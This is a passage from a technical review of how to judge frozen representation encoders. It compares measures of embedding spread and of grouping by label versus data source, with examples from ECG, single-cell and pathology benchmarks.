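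Garrido and colleagues describe high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good accuracy. On a dataset of car models, for example, the best VICReg encoder did not have the highest rank. They also advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same method, because methods also differ in ways other than rank.

Thilak and colleagues then compared RankMe with LiDAR on encoders from five methods. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of encoder pairs that the measure and the probe rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. For SimCLR, τ was 0.50 with RankMe and 0.82 with LiDAR. For VICReg, it was 0.21 and 0.81.

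Part of LiDAR's advantage seems to come from the altered images and not from the formula. On I-JEPA, a method that predicts the embeddings of hidden parts of an image, RankMe had a τ of 0.58 on clean images and 0.75 on altered ones, against 0.82 for LiDAR. When the researchers chose I-JEPA's settings at random, RankMe's τ on altered images was 0.90, higher than LiDAR's. In that experiment, selecting an encoder with LiDAR still gave a higher accuracy (66.9%) than selecting one with RankMe (53.4%). The best encoder available had an accuracy of 69.0%.

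LiDAR correlated negatively with accuracy for some VICReg encoders with long embeddings. Its scores also depend on how each method alters its inputs, which makes scores from different methods hard to compare.

### Larger and stricter tests

Garrido and colleagues advised against using RankMe to compare models from different developers, which is what people who download a finished encoder usually want to do. Arputharaj and colleagues tested RankMe for such comparisons on 260 vision models and six datasets, computing it on each encoder's own output. Garrido and colleagues had computed it on the output of a projector, a small network attached to the encoder during training that developers rarely release.

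Across all models, the rank correlation between RankMe and the accuracy of a linear probe was between 0.09 and 0.46, depending on the dataset. Within a single family of architectures it was much higher, for example 0.82 for ConvNeXt models and 0.90 for RegNet models on the CIFAR-100 image dataset.

The positive correlation between RankMe and accuracy probably results more from model size than from spread. RankMe can't exceed the number of coordinates in an embedding, and the larger models in a family tend to have both longer embeddings and higher accuracy. Arputharaj and colleagues therefore also divided RankMe by the number of coordinates. Before the division, 23 of the 24 combinations of architecture and dataset showed a significant positive correlation. Afterwards, only one did, and eight showed a significant negative correlation.

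The results were better for the 32 self-supervised models. For these, RankMe divided by the number of coordinates had a correlation with accuracy of 0.50 to 0.61 on three of the six datasets. Another measure, of how evenly embeddings cover the sphere, did well on five datasets for the self-supervised models and on none for the supervised ones. This makes sense if measures of spread mainly detect collapse, because collapse is a real danger mainly in self-supervised training. The evidence is limited, though, because it comes from only 32 models.

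The study also contradicts the idea behind α-ReQ, that an α near 1 is best. If that were true, accuracy should rise with α among models whose α is below 1, but it fell on all three datasets where the researchers found a significant correlation, with coefficients from −0.32 to −0.54. The fitted value of α also depends on which eigenvalues are included, since real spectra often don't follow a power law along their whole length. The most consistent predictor in the study was low intrinsic dimension, which is estimated from distances between near neighbours and doesn't measure overall spread.

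*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* provides a stricter test, because the correct answer was known. Kakati (2026) trained small encoders on artificial images generated from three numbers, two for the shape of a pattern and one for its energy, and fitted linear readouts to recover these numbers from the frozen embeddings at each saved checkpoint. In nine of ten runs, the readouts improved, then suddenly got worse and never returned to their best level. Over the same period, the training loss kept falling and RankMe rose.

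The checkpoint with the highest RankMe had an R² (the share of variance that the readouts predict) a median of 0.21 below that of the best checkpoint, which was no better than choosing the last checkpoint. Choosing by LiDAR gave the same median loss. α-ReQ tended to choose early checkpoints, so it did better in the runs that declined but lost accuracy in the runs that didn't.

Each encoder that declined had lost a particular combination of the three numbers while keeping other combinations. Effective rank measures how evenly the variance is divided, so it can rise while one useful direction disappears. The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't establish how often. Kakati used one image generator and a simplified version of the LeJEPA training method. With LeJEPA's anti-collapse term at its recommended strength, three of ten runs declined.

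Spread also seems unrelated to some abilities, such as representing which shape is in which position. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (Chung and Kim, 2026) tested 26 encoders on this ability.

### The argument for an isotropic Gaussian

LeJEPA, the training method in Kakati's experiment, is based on a theoretical argument by Balestriero and LeCun that an encoder's embeddings should follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same variance in every direction, if nobody knows which tasks the encoder will be used for. They keep the total variance fixed and ask how best to divide it among the directions.

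One of their proofs concerns linear probes with a penalty on large weights. Along a direction with variance λ, such a probe recovers a fraction Nλ / (Nλ + c) of the signal, where N is the number of training examples and c is the strength of the penalty. When c = 0.1N and the four eigenvalues from the earlier example are all 2.5, the probe recovers 2.5 / 2.6 = 96% of the signal along every direction. When they are 9.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it recovers 99% along the strong direction and 50% along each weak one.

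The uneven embeddings are therefore much worse for a task that depends on a weak direction, but slightly better for a task that depends on the strong one. Balestriero and LeCun prove only that every uneven spread has some task on which it gives a more biased probe than an even spread. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) objects that this is a worst-case result, and that natural tasks have structure that uneven embeddings can match. If most tasks use the strong directions, an uneven spread is an advantage.

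The formula also suggests that spread should matter most when labels are scarce, because a fixed penalty c has more effect when N is small. Consistent with this, *Exploring the Gap Between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning* (He and Ozay, 2022) found that the evenness of the eigenvalues affects accuracy particularly when there are few labels.

Another proof shows that, for linear probes without a penalty, an uneven spread makes the probe's weights vary more from one training set to the next. The total variance of the weights is proportional to the sum of 1/λ over the eigenvalues λ, which is 1.6 for four eigenvalues of 2.5 and 30.1 for the uneven eigenvalues.

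The weights are least certain along the directions where the embeddings vary least, so errors in those weights hardly change the predictions. For ordinary least squares, the larger errors and the smaller variation cancel exactly. The errors do matter under distribution shift if the new inputs vary more along those directions than the training inputs did.

Balestriero and LeCun show that the bias of probes that average the labels of nearby points, such as k-NN, depends on how steeply the density of the embeddings changes. An isotropic Gaussian minimises this bias when the total variance is fixed. This result also assumes no knowledge of the tasks.

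### Does LeJEPA produce isotropic embeddings?

LeJEPA uses a penalty called SIGReg to push embeddings towards the ideal distribution. At each training step, SIGReg projects a batch of embeddings onto random directions and tests whether each projection looks like a standard bell curve. If the projection onto every direction is a standard bell curve, the whole distribution is an isotropic Gaussian. A large LeJEPA encoder reached 79% on ImageNet with a linear probe, without several of the usual tricks for preventing collapse.

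That result is good, but it doesn't show that isotropy is the reason. Das and Chaudhari found that SIGReg often fails to detect collapse. They took batches of 256 embeddings with 64 coordinates, restricted them to a random 48-dimensional subspace and adjusted them to minimise the penalty. Every batch passed the test, and 90% still passed when restricted to 32 dimensions.

The reason is sampling noise. In a random direction, the variance of a cloud that fills only 48 of 64 dimensions typically differs from 1 by about 0.10. The variance of 256 points from a true Gaussian differs from 1 by about 0.09 by chance. Testing more directions doesn't reduce this noise, but larger batches do. With 1,024 points, the noise falls to about 0.04, and the test detected the collapsed batches.

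They also found that LeJEPA's trained embeddings are not isotropic. Their participation ratio stayed far below the number of coordinates throughout training. The length of an embedding also depended on its direction, which can't happen in an isotropic Gaussian. This dependence comes from the other part of LeJEPA's training loss, which pulls together the embeddings of different crops of a photograph. When those embeddings point in different directions, shortening them reduces the loss. Ambiguous photographs therefore end up with shorter embeddings than clear ones.

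Das and Chaudhari then tested whether a stricter or a looser target works better. On ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet, encoders trained with SIGReg reached 78.9%. Penalties that better enforce the isotropic Gaussian raised this to 80.0%. Dropping the requirement that length and direction be independent raised it to 81.0%, and a refined version of this looser penalty reached 82.4%.

The looser target still requires directions that cover the sphere evenly, although the paper's title suggests a case against isotropy. Das and Chaudhari prove that embeddings which meet this target have nearly the same average squared value along every direction, to within 2/√d, or 12.5% for embeddings with d = 256 coordinates. Their experiments are therefore stronger evidence against the Gaussian than against an even spread.

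Their comparison with older methods raises doubts about whether an even spread is needed. For encoders of the same size, trained on ImageNet for 400 epochs (passes through the data), their method reached 76.7%. DINO and a related method, iBOT, reached 78.2% and 79.8%, though neither aims for an isotropic (even) distribution. High accuracy therefore doesn't require isotropy, but the comparison doesn't show that isotropy hurts, because the training recipes differ in other ways too.

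### Can clustered embeddings be isotropic?

In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus and Attieh (2024) argue that isotropy conflicts with the clustering a classifier needs. They measure clustering with the silhouette score. For each point, this takes the average distance to the nearest other class, subtracts the average distance to the point's own class, and divides by the larger of the two. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated clusters. They reason that clustering requires points of the same class to be close together, whereas isotropy requires all points to be far apart, so the two are compatible only if no two points have the same label.

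They tested this by adjusting sentence and word embeddings directly to improve a linear classifier. Over 1,000 steps on each of four tasks, the embeddings became more clustered and less isotropic. The correlation between the clustering and isotropy scores ranged from −0.81 to −0.98.

However, the argument fails as a general proof. A counterexample is three equally large classes, each collapsed to a single point, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the corners of an equilateral triangle. The silhouette score is 1, the maximum. The variance is 0.5 along both axes and the covariance is zero, so the embeddings are also perfectly isotropic by the measure that Mickus and Attieh use. The argument mistakenly replaces isotropy with the sum of all squared distances, which also depends on the overall scale of the embeddings. Doubling every embedding doubles all the distances but doesn't change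 how evenly the variance is divided among directions.

Tight clusters do conflict with isotropy when there are too few classes. If each of C classes collapses to a point, the embeddings can vary along at most C − 1 directions. One of the four tasks was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using embeddings of 384 numbers. With perfect clusters, these embeddings would vary along only one direction out of 384, so isotropy had to fall. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and embeddings of 768 numbers, tight clusters and equal variances could coexist.

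Requiring embeddings to follow a Gaussian is stricter than requiring equal variances, because a Gaussian has a single peak and leaves no gaps between classes. A linear probe can still separate classes that have no gap between them. Suppose 512-dimensional embeddings follow an isotropic Gaussian and an item is labeled "ill" whenever its first coordinate is positive. A linear probe can separate the two classes perfectly, even though the silhouette score is about 0.001. A k-NN probe would do badly, because the other 511 coordinates dominate the distances.

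The two papers also deal with different situations. Balestriero and LeCun ask how to spread embeddings before anyone knows the labels. Mickus and Attieh study embeddings optimised for known labels, and they measured them only on the training data. They acknowledge that isotropy might still help on new data by keeping embeddings from being tied to one set of classes.

Mickus and Attieh's review of research on text embeddings suggests that the value of isotropy depends on the task. Several studies found that it helped with rating the similarity of sentences, searching documents and matching texts across languages. These tasks need graded similarities, which tight clusters can distort. If embeddings cluster by language, for example, a French sentence may be closer to unrelated French sentences than to its English translation. Some studies found that less isotropic embeddings worked better for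 classification. Mickus and Attieh also warn that most of the evidence for isotropy relies on poor measures of it.

### Spread and the two hospitals

Even a perfect measure of spread would miss the two-hospital problem. On balanced data, the disease coordinate has a variance of 1 and the hospital coordinate has a variance of h². With h = 0.2, the participation ratio is (1 + 0.04)² / (1² + 0.04²) = 1.08. With h = 5, it is (1 + 25)² / (1² + 25²) = 1.08. The two encoders get the same score, although a probe trained on data where disease and hospital coincide fails only on the second encoder.

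Refining the formula would not help, because swapping the two coordinates of the h = 0.2 embeddings and multiplying them by five gives exactly the h = 5 embeddings. RankMe, α-ReQ, mean cosine similarity and uniformity do not depend on the order of the coordinates or the overall scale, so each gives the same value for both encoders. LiDAR would help only if the altered copies of a recording differed in the traces left by the hospital's machine. Otherwise, it counts those traces as a real difference between patients.

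Spreading embeddings over more directions can make them less safe. As h rises from 0.2 to 1, the participation ratio rises from 1.08 to 2, the maximum in two dimensions. Meanwhile, the probe's score for an ill patient at hospital A falls from 0.96 to 0, where the score no longer indicates whether the patient is ill.

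## Do embeddings group by meaning or by dataset of origin?

Measures of grouping, unlike measures of spread, can distinguish the two hospital encoders. They require every recording to be labeled with its diagnosis and hospital. They measure separability, which is how far apart the groups lie, once with the recordings grouped by diagnosis and once with them grouped by hospital.

### Four measures of grouping

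In the two-hospital example, one recording from each combination of diagnosis and hospital gives four points. The ill patients are at (1, h) for hospital B and (1, −h) for hospital A, and the healthy patients are at (−1, h) for B and (−1, −h) for A.

k-NN label agreement is the share of an item's k nearest neighbours that have the same label as the item, averaged over all items. With h = 0.2 and k = 1, the nearest neighbour of the ill patient at B is the ill patient at A. Every other recording's nearest neighbour also has the same diagnosis and comes from the other hospital, so the agreement is 100% for diagnosis and 0% for hospital. With h = 5, it is the other way round.

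Centroid separation compares the average positions (centroids) of the groups. The ill recordings have their centroid at (1, 0) and the healthy ones at (−1, 0), a distance of 2. This distance means little without knowing how much each group scatters, so researchers normalise it, for example by dividing it by the typical distance of a recording from its own centroid. That typical distance is h in the example, so the separation by diagnosis is 2/h, which is 10 for the first encoder and 0.4 for the second.

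The silhouette score is the one Mickus and Attieh used, with either the diagnoses or the hospitals as the classes. With h = 0.2, the ill patient at B is 0.4 from the other ill patient and on average 2.02 from the healthy ones, so that patient's score by diagnosis is (2.02 − 0.4) / 2.02 = 0.80.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how closely clusters of embeddings match the labels. An algorithm first forms the clusters without using the labels, and the two groupings are then compared pair by pair. Suppose recordings 1, 2 and 3 are labelled ill, 4, 5 and 6 are labelled healthy, and the algorithm puts 1 and 2 in one cluster and the other four in another. Of the 15 pairs, 4 are together in both groupings and 6 are apart in both, so the groupings agree on 10. Random clusters of the same sizes would agree with the labels on 7.6 pairs on average. The index rescales the result so that chance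 gives 0 and a perfect match gives 1. Here it is (10 − 7.6) / (15 − 7.6) = 0.32.

| | Diagnosis, h = 0.2 | Hospital, h = 0.2 | Diagnosis, h = 5 | Hospital, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN agreement (k = 1) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Centroid separation | 10 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Silhouette | 0.80 | −0.39 | −0.39 | 0.80 |
| ARI, two clusters | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

(The −0.5 is a result of having only four recordings. With hundreds, two unrelated groupings have an ARI close to 0.)

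All four measures distinguish the encoders here, but they can disagree on larger samples. With a hundred recordings near each corner, the ten nearest neighbours of every recording would come from its own corner and share both its diagnosis and its hospital. The k-NN agreement would then be 100% for both labels and both encoders, while centroid separation would stay as it is in the table. High k-NN agreement therefore shows that a property is present in the embeddings, and the other measures better indicate whether it dominates them.

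### One score for the label and one for the source

Researchers compute each measure twice, once for diagnosis and once for hospital, because an encoder can easily do well on either score alone. The diagnosis score should be high and the hospital score low. A completely collapsed encoder, which gives every input the same embedding, mixes the hospitals perfectly but also fails to separate the diagnoses. *Omics data integration in computational biology*, a review of methods for combining cell datasets, makes this point about scores that measure only mixing.

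The review also points out that two datasets with no cell types in common should not mix. Similarly, if one hospital treats only children, its recordings really do differ from other hospitals', and a good encoder should put many of them in a region of their own. A low score for the source is a sensible target only if the sources have comparable patients.

### Six heart-signal encoders

In *Looking Beyond Accuracy*, Filice and colleagues computed both kinds of score for six ECG encoders and reported them alongside accuracy. They used four public datasets: one from Europe (PTB-XL), two from the Americas (CODE-15% and Georgia), and one from Asia (Chapman-Shaoxing-Ningbo).

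The encoders come from four families, which differ mainly in pretraining. ECGFounder learned to predict doctors' diagnoses, and a recording can have more than one. ECG-FM learned without diagnoses, by filling in hidden stretches of a recording and by matching adjacent segments. HuBERT-ECG, which comes in three sizes, learned to predict the automatically generated cluster that a hidden piece of a recording belongs to. ECG-JEPA learned to predict the embeddings of hidden pieces from the visible pieces.

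Filice and colleagues froze all six encoders and trained five kinds of classifier on the embeddings: logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, boosted trees and a small neural network. They tested each by 15-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into 15 parts and tests a classifier on each part after training it on the other 14. For each encoder and dataset, they reported the median F1 of the best classifier at up to four sample sizes, from under 500 recordings to over 5,000. The two tasks were to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and conduction disturbances, disorders in which the heart's electrical signal is delayed or blocked. PTB-XL had too few cases of atrial fibrillation, so that task covers three datasets.

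They then examined the embeddings in three ways. First, they used SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the numbers the classifier received. For each encoder, they found the 50 most influential numbers on each dataset and measured how many of them the datasets shared. They reasoned that if an encoder captures the disease itself, the same numbers should be influential on every dataset. Second, they drew the embeddings as two-dimensional maps with UMAP, which can distort distances. Third, they computed k-NN agreement with ten neighbours, centroid separation and ARI, for both the diagnosis and the dataset.

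The table below shows the results for atrial fibrillation. The F1 column averages the scores on the three datasets, with 500 to 2,499 recordings from each.

| Encoder | F1 | k-NN, diagnosis | k-NN, dataset | ARI, diagnosis | ARI, dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| ECG-FM | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| HuBERT-ECG small | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
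| HuBERT-ECG base | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| HuBERT-ECG large | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.70 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The two extremes are ECGFounder, whose clusters mostly follow the diagnosis, and ECG-JEPA, whose clusters match the datasets perfectly and are unrelated to the diagnosis. ECG-JEPA's F1 on the Georgia dataset was 0.63. Calling every recording ill would score higher on balanced data, with a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and so an F1 of 0.67.

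Filice and colleagues conclude that embeddings which preserve the dataset's structure tend to separate diagnoses poorly, and that accuracy alone is not enough to judge an encoder.

### Do the separability scores add anything to F1?

The diagnosis scores mostly wouldn't have changed which encoder someone chose. For atrial fibrillation, they rank the encoders in the same order as F1 does, apart from near-ties. This is unsurprising, since k-NN agreement is close to the accuracy of a k-NN probe.

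The dataset scores measure something that F1 largely misses. Filice and colleagues trained and tested each classifier within a single dataset, where every recording has the same technical traces, so those traces could hardly affect F1. For conduction disturbances, ECG-JEPA and the three HuBERT-ECG encoders all had a mean F1 of 0.74 to 0.75 across the four datasets, but dataset ARI was 0.98 for ECG-JEPA and 0.42 to 0.47 for the HuBERT-ECG encoders.

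This comparison is also evidence against the claim that stronger grouping by dataset weakens grouping by diagnosis. ECG-JEPA separated the datasets far more strongly than HuBERT-ECG did, yet had higher k-NN agreement for conduction disturbances (0.66 against 0.57 to 0.62). The overall pattern is based on two good encoders and four poor ones, three of which are versions of the same model.

Testing whether a strong dataset signal does any harm would require training a classifier on one dataset and scoring it on another. The researchers applied classifiers trained on CODE-15%, where every encoder had its best F1, to the other datasets. But they used these classifiers only to rank the influential numbers and did not report their F1 on the other datasets.

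The raw k-NN scores also make the good encoders look better than they are, because chance levels differ. With two equally common diagnoses, half of a recording's neighbours share its diagnosis by chance. With three equally large datasets only a third share its dataset, and with four only a quarter. Rescaling each score so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1 gives ECGFounder 0.76 for atrial fibrillation and 0.58 for the dataset. For conduction disturbances it gets 0.58 for the diagnosis and 0.61 for the dataset. In other words, even the best encoder's neighbourhoods reflect the dataset about as strongly as they reflect this diagnosis. (This assumes the scores used equal numbers of recordings from each dataset, as the UMAP plots did.)

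Some of that dataset signal may be legitimate. "Conduction disturbance" covers ten disorders in PTB-XL but only three in CODE-15%, so the ill patients in the two datasets have partly different diseases. But a perfect score like ECG-JEPA's could also come from something as crude as a difference in voltage scale that its preprocessing does not remove. The benchmark does not distinguish between these causes.

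Pretraining also complicates the comparison. Some of the encoders had been pretrained on some of the test datasets, and Filice and colleagues say they knew of no open ECG dataset that was new to all the encoders. ECGFounder had a further advantage because it learned from diagnoses, so its training rewarded something close to grouping recordings by diagnosis.

The SHAP test was the least successful. As predicted, ECG-FM and ECGFounder generally shared more influential coordinates across datasets than the weaker encoders did. But for atrial fibrillation, ECGFounder had the best F1 and an overlap of only 36%. Filice and colleagues suggest that it generalises so well that 36% is enough, but that kind of explanation could reconcile the test with any result. Redundancy is a simpler explanation. If an encoder records the same property in 25 coordinates, a classifier can rely on any of them, so the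 top 50 coordinates can change between datasets while the information stays the same.

Selecting 50 numbers may also have affected the separability scores. Filice and colleagues say they studied each embedding space using its most influential numbers, meaning those that help predict the diagnosis. If they computed the scores on only those numbers, the selection favoured separation by diagnosis, and the full embeddings may separate datasets more strongly than reported.

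They also report that larger HuBERT-ECG models group more by dataset and less by diagnosis, but their figures hardly support this. From the small to the large model, dataset k-NN agreement fell from 0.91 to 0.90 for atrial fibrillation and stayed at 0.82 for conduction disturbances.

### How cell biologists measure mixing

Biologists who study single cells have used paired scores like these for longer. Their instruments count the RNA molecules from thousands of genes in each cell, and the counts depend partly on the laboratory, the protocol and the machine. Cells processed together form a batch. Many programs are designed to remove the differences between batches while keeping those between cell types, so their developers need to check both. *A benchmark of batch-effect correction methods for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (2020) scored the purity of cell types and the mixing of batches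 separately, then combined the two in an F1 score.

Two of the field's measures assess batch mixing in small neighbourhoods. One of them, kBET, tests whether the batches among a cell's nearest neighbours occur in about the same proportions as in the whole dataset. If two batches are equally large, a neighbourhood of 50 cells passes when 27 come from one batch and fails when 45 do. The score is the share of neighbourhoods that pass.

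LISI gives the effective number of batches in a neighbourhood, 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …), where p₁, p₂, … are the batches' shares. This is the participation ratio with batch shares in place of eigenvalues. Two equal batches give 2, and a 90 to 10 split gives 1 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 1.22. The same formula works for cell types, where a value near 1 is best.

Luecken, Büttner and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics*, combined these and other measures into scIB, which has become the standard test. They used 14 measures to compare 16 methods on more than 1.2 million cells. They computed kBET separately within each cell type, so that a batch with unusually many cells of one type would not look like a technical fault. The overall score gives 60% of the weight to conservation of biology and 40% to removal of batch effects.

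The 60/40 split is a choice, and it can decide the ranking. A method that scores 0.8 for biology and 0.4 for mixing gets 0.64 overall, while one that scores 0.5 and 0.9 gets 0.66. With a 70/30 split, the first method would win by 0.68 to 0.62. Methods that mix batches more thoroughly often lose biological differences between cells. In the lung data, for example, the batches came partly from the airways and partly from the surrounding tissue, and the cells lining blood vessels function differently in the two locations. Some methods merged these cells and others kept them apart. Luecken and colleagues acknowledge that the better result depends on whether the user wants to remove differences due to location or study them.

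The silhouette score is a poor measure of mixing because it can be 0, which researchers had taken to mean perfect mixing, even when some datasets are far apart. Suppose the recordings from hospitals A and B overlap completely, and so do those from C and D, but the two pairs are far apart. A recording from A is on average 1 unit from other recordings at A, 1 unit from those at B, and 10 units from those at C and D. The silhouette score uses only the nearest other group, which is B, so it is (1 − 1) / 1 = 0.

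Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, found this error in real data. On bone-marrow cells from several donors at each of several sites, the silhouette-based mixing score was higher for embeddings with stronger batch effects. They found 66 papers in Nature journals that used such scores. Their corrected version, BRAS, averages the distance over all other groups. In the example, this gives (1 + 10 + 10) / 3 = 7 and a silhouette of (7 − 1) / 7 = 0.86, which correctly indicates poor mixing. Newer work has begun to use BRAS, including the evaluation of *Stack*, a 2026 single-cell model.

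For cell types, the silhouette has a different weakness in that it rewards compact, round clusters, although a cluster's shape has no biological meaning. *On metrics for subpopulation detection in single-cell and spatial omics data* recommends caution for the same reason and argues for measures based on local neighbourhoods. In the tests by Rautenstrauch and Ohler, ARI ranked the embeddings reliably.

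### Foundation models against plain PCA

Single-cell researchers also compare their encoders with simple baselines, which the heart-signal benchmark lacks. The usual baseline, which uses no neural network or pretraining, selects the 2,000 genes whose activity varies most. It often then reduces them to 50 numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance.

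*Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* (Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues, 2025) tested frozen versions of the encoders Geneformer and scGPT on five datasets. Simply selecting the variable genes beat both encoders at grouping cells by type. On pancreas cells from five sources, the clusters in Geneformer's embeddings mostly followed the batch. Batch effects also explained a larger share of the variance in Geneformer's embeddings than in the original data, so the encoder had amplified them.

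ECG researchers could make the same comparison with the original data. If the raw recordings from the four heart datasets already separate perfectly, ECG-JEPA only failed to remove an existing difference. If they don't, the model made the datasets easier to tell apart.

On two complex datasets, both of which were in its pretraining data, scGPT mixed batches better than two established correction methods, Harmony and scVI. Kedzierska and colleagues could not tell whether this overlap explained the result. Having seen a dataset in pretraining did not reliably help either encoder group the dataset's cells by type.

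Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking*, repeated the comparison with 13 encoders and 13 datasets. Six of the datasets appeared after October 2025, too late for any encoder to have trained on them. On a dataset of stomach cells with 20 cell types and four batches, PCA reached an ARI of 0.65. Only SCimilarity did better, with 0.68, and the next best encoder reached about 0.57. Across all datasets and measures, PCA came second to SCimilarity. Three encoders mixed batches better than PCA by kBET, but most of them had trouble separating biology from technical noise.

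In this benchmark, grouping scores showed differences between encoders that accuracy after training did not. Hou and colleagues trained a classifier for each encoder, in some cases adjusting the encoder too. Nearly all the encoders then labelled at least 98% of cells correctly, as did PCA. scBERT and GenePT-w reached this accuracy even though their frozen embeddings grouped cells so badly that their silhouette scores were negative. A biologist exploring a new tissue has no labels to train a classifier with, so the grouping scores are the relevant measure for that use.

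Embeddings that group poorly by cell type can still be useful for other tasks. GenePT-w, which represents a cell as a weighted sum of its genes' embeddings, was among the best encoders at predicting the effect of altering two genes at once, a task in which the effects of the two changes roughly add up.

Geneformer's developers report a more favourable result. In *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger version with 316 million parameters. A classifier distinguished 159 combinations of tissue and cell type more accurately from the model's frozen embeddings than from the original gene counts, even when the counts were limited to variable genes. The embeddings still differed between whole-cell and nucleus-only sequencing.

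Hou and colleagues also used a Geneformer with 316 million parameters and found no consistent advantage over PCA. The two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues argue that a classifier that uses the full embedding is the best test of separability, but it tests only whether the embedding contains information about cell type. A clustering algorithm has no labels to guide it, so it groups cells by the largest differences in the embedding, whether or not those reflect cell type.

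Implementation also affects results. Hou and colleagues had to repair CellFM's released code before they could extract embeddings, and the model ranked near the bottom in several of their tests. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis* (2026) places CellFM in the top three of eleven models, in a ranking that also counts ease of use.

### Scoring well by training on the labels

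A model can get excellent grouping scores without producing good embeddings. *Limitations of cell embedding metrics assessed using drifting islands* (Wang, Leskovec and Regev, 2025) demonstrates this with Islander, a three-layer network trained directly on cell-type labels. On 11 collections of human cells, Islander had a higher overall scIB score than every other method tested, including Geneformer and scGPT.

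Islander's embeddings were still misleading. In the developing lung, several types of connective-tissue cell form a continuum, but Islander split them into separate clusters. The positions of these clusters were largely arbitrary. Across three training runs with similar scores, 14 different cell types appeared among the five nearest neighbours of one cell type. When Wang and colleagues scored the same embeddings using broader cell-type labels, Islander got 0.523, below PCA (0.557) and well below the best method (0.701).

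ECGFounder is only partly comparable to Islander. Islander learned from the labels of the cells it was scored on, whereas ECGFounder trained on more than ten million recordings. The four test datasets together have fewer than 400,000, so most of what ECGFounder learned must have come from other patients, and its grouping by atrial fibrillation is a real achievement. But the grouping scores cover two diagnoses of a kind it was trained to predict. They don't measure how it arranges diseases outside its training labels, or whether it places mild and severe cases of one disease in a sensible order.

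### Separability by patient group

Embeddings can also group recordings by the kind of patient they came from. *FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a fairness benchmark for medical-imaging models, measures how separable patient subgroups are in the embedding space, according to Filice and colleagues. In the two-hospital example, h could stand for the patient's sex instead. If most of the ill patients in the training data were men, a probe on the h = 5 encoder would learn to label men as ill.

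But a low score is not always the right goal for patient groups. The Cornell criterion, a common ECG test for an enlarged left ventricle, uses a threshold of 2.8 millivolts for men and 2.0 for women. A probe can apply the right threshold only if it gets some information about sex, either from the embeddings or separately. Computing the diagnosis score within each group is therefore also useful. An overall k-NN agreement of 0.88 could be the average of 0.95 for men and 0.81 for women, and neither the overall score nor the separability of the sexes would show that difference.

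## Can a test on frozen embeddings predict failure at a new hospital?

The heart-signal benchmark showed that some encoders group recordings strongly by dataset, but it did not test whether this grouping causes wrong diagnoses. Researchers who work on tissue images tested this by measuring how strongly the hospital shapes each encoder's frozen embeddings, training probes on data in which hospital and disease coincide, and comparing the two results.

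### How a hospital marks its slides

A pathology laboratory preserves a piece of tissue with chemicals, cuts it into thin sections and stains them. The usual stain, haematoxylin and eosin, turns cell nuclei purple and most other structures pink. A scanner makes a digital image of each glass slide. These images are so large that researchers cut them into small square patches and compute an embedding for each patch.

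The review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* lists differences between hospitals in tissue preservation, section thickness, staining, scanners and magnification. Some of these differences are easy to see. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) shows that in Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node slides from Dutch hospitals, the patches from Utrecht are much more purple than those from Nijmegen.

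The PLISM dataset separates these technical effects from the tissue itself. It contains consecutive sections of the same 46 kinds of human tissue, stained in 13 ways and each scanned with seven scanners, which gives 91 images of nearly the same material. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) plots the embeddings of 225 patches once for each scanner. The cloud of points keeps roughly the same shape but shifts from scanner to scanner, as it does between hospitals in the two-hospital example. The plot covers only one encoder, one stain and two directions in the embedding space, so the real effect may be less regular.

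The scanner also seems to explain much of what looks like a hospital effect. Filiot and colleagues clustered the encoder Phikon-v2's embeddings of slides from five Camelyon hospitals. Three hospitals used the same model of scanner, and their patches formed a single cloud. The other two each used a different scanner, and their patches formed separate clouds. The clusters matched the hospitals with an adjusted Rand index of 0.46 and tumour status with 0.00.

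### The Robustness Index

To score an encoder, researchers take one patch at a time as the anchor and sort its neighbours by whether they share its biology (for example, tumour or normal) and whether they come from the same medical centre.

| | Same centre | Other centre |
|---|---|---|
| Same biology | SS | SO |
| Other biology | OS | OO |

An SS neighbour shares both the anchor's biology and its centre, so either could explain why it is close, and an OO neighbour shares neither. The informative neighbours are SO, which share the anchor's biology but come from another centre, and OS, which come from the same centre but have different biology.

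De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the Robustness Index as a ratio. They took the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch, counted those with the same biology, and divided by the number from the same centre:

ratio = (SS + SO) / (SS + OS)

Ten encoders were scored on 2,000 patches from five types of cancer and five centres. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, with 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

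PathoROB, a larger benchmark published in June 2026, uses the same name for a proportion between 0 and 1:

proportion = SO / (SO + OS)

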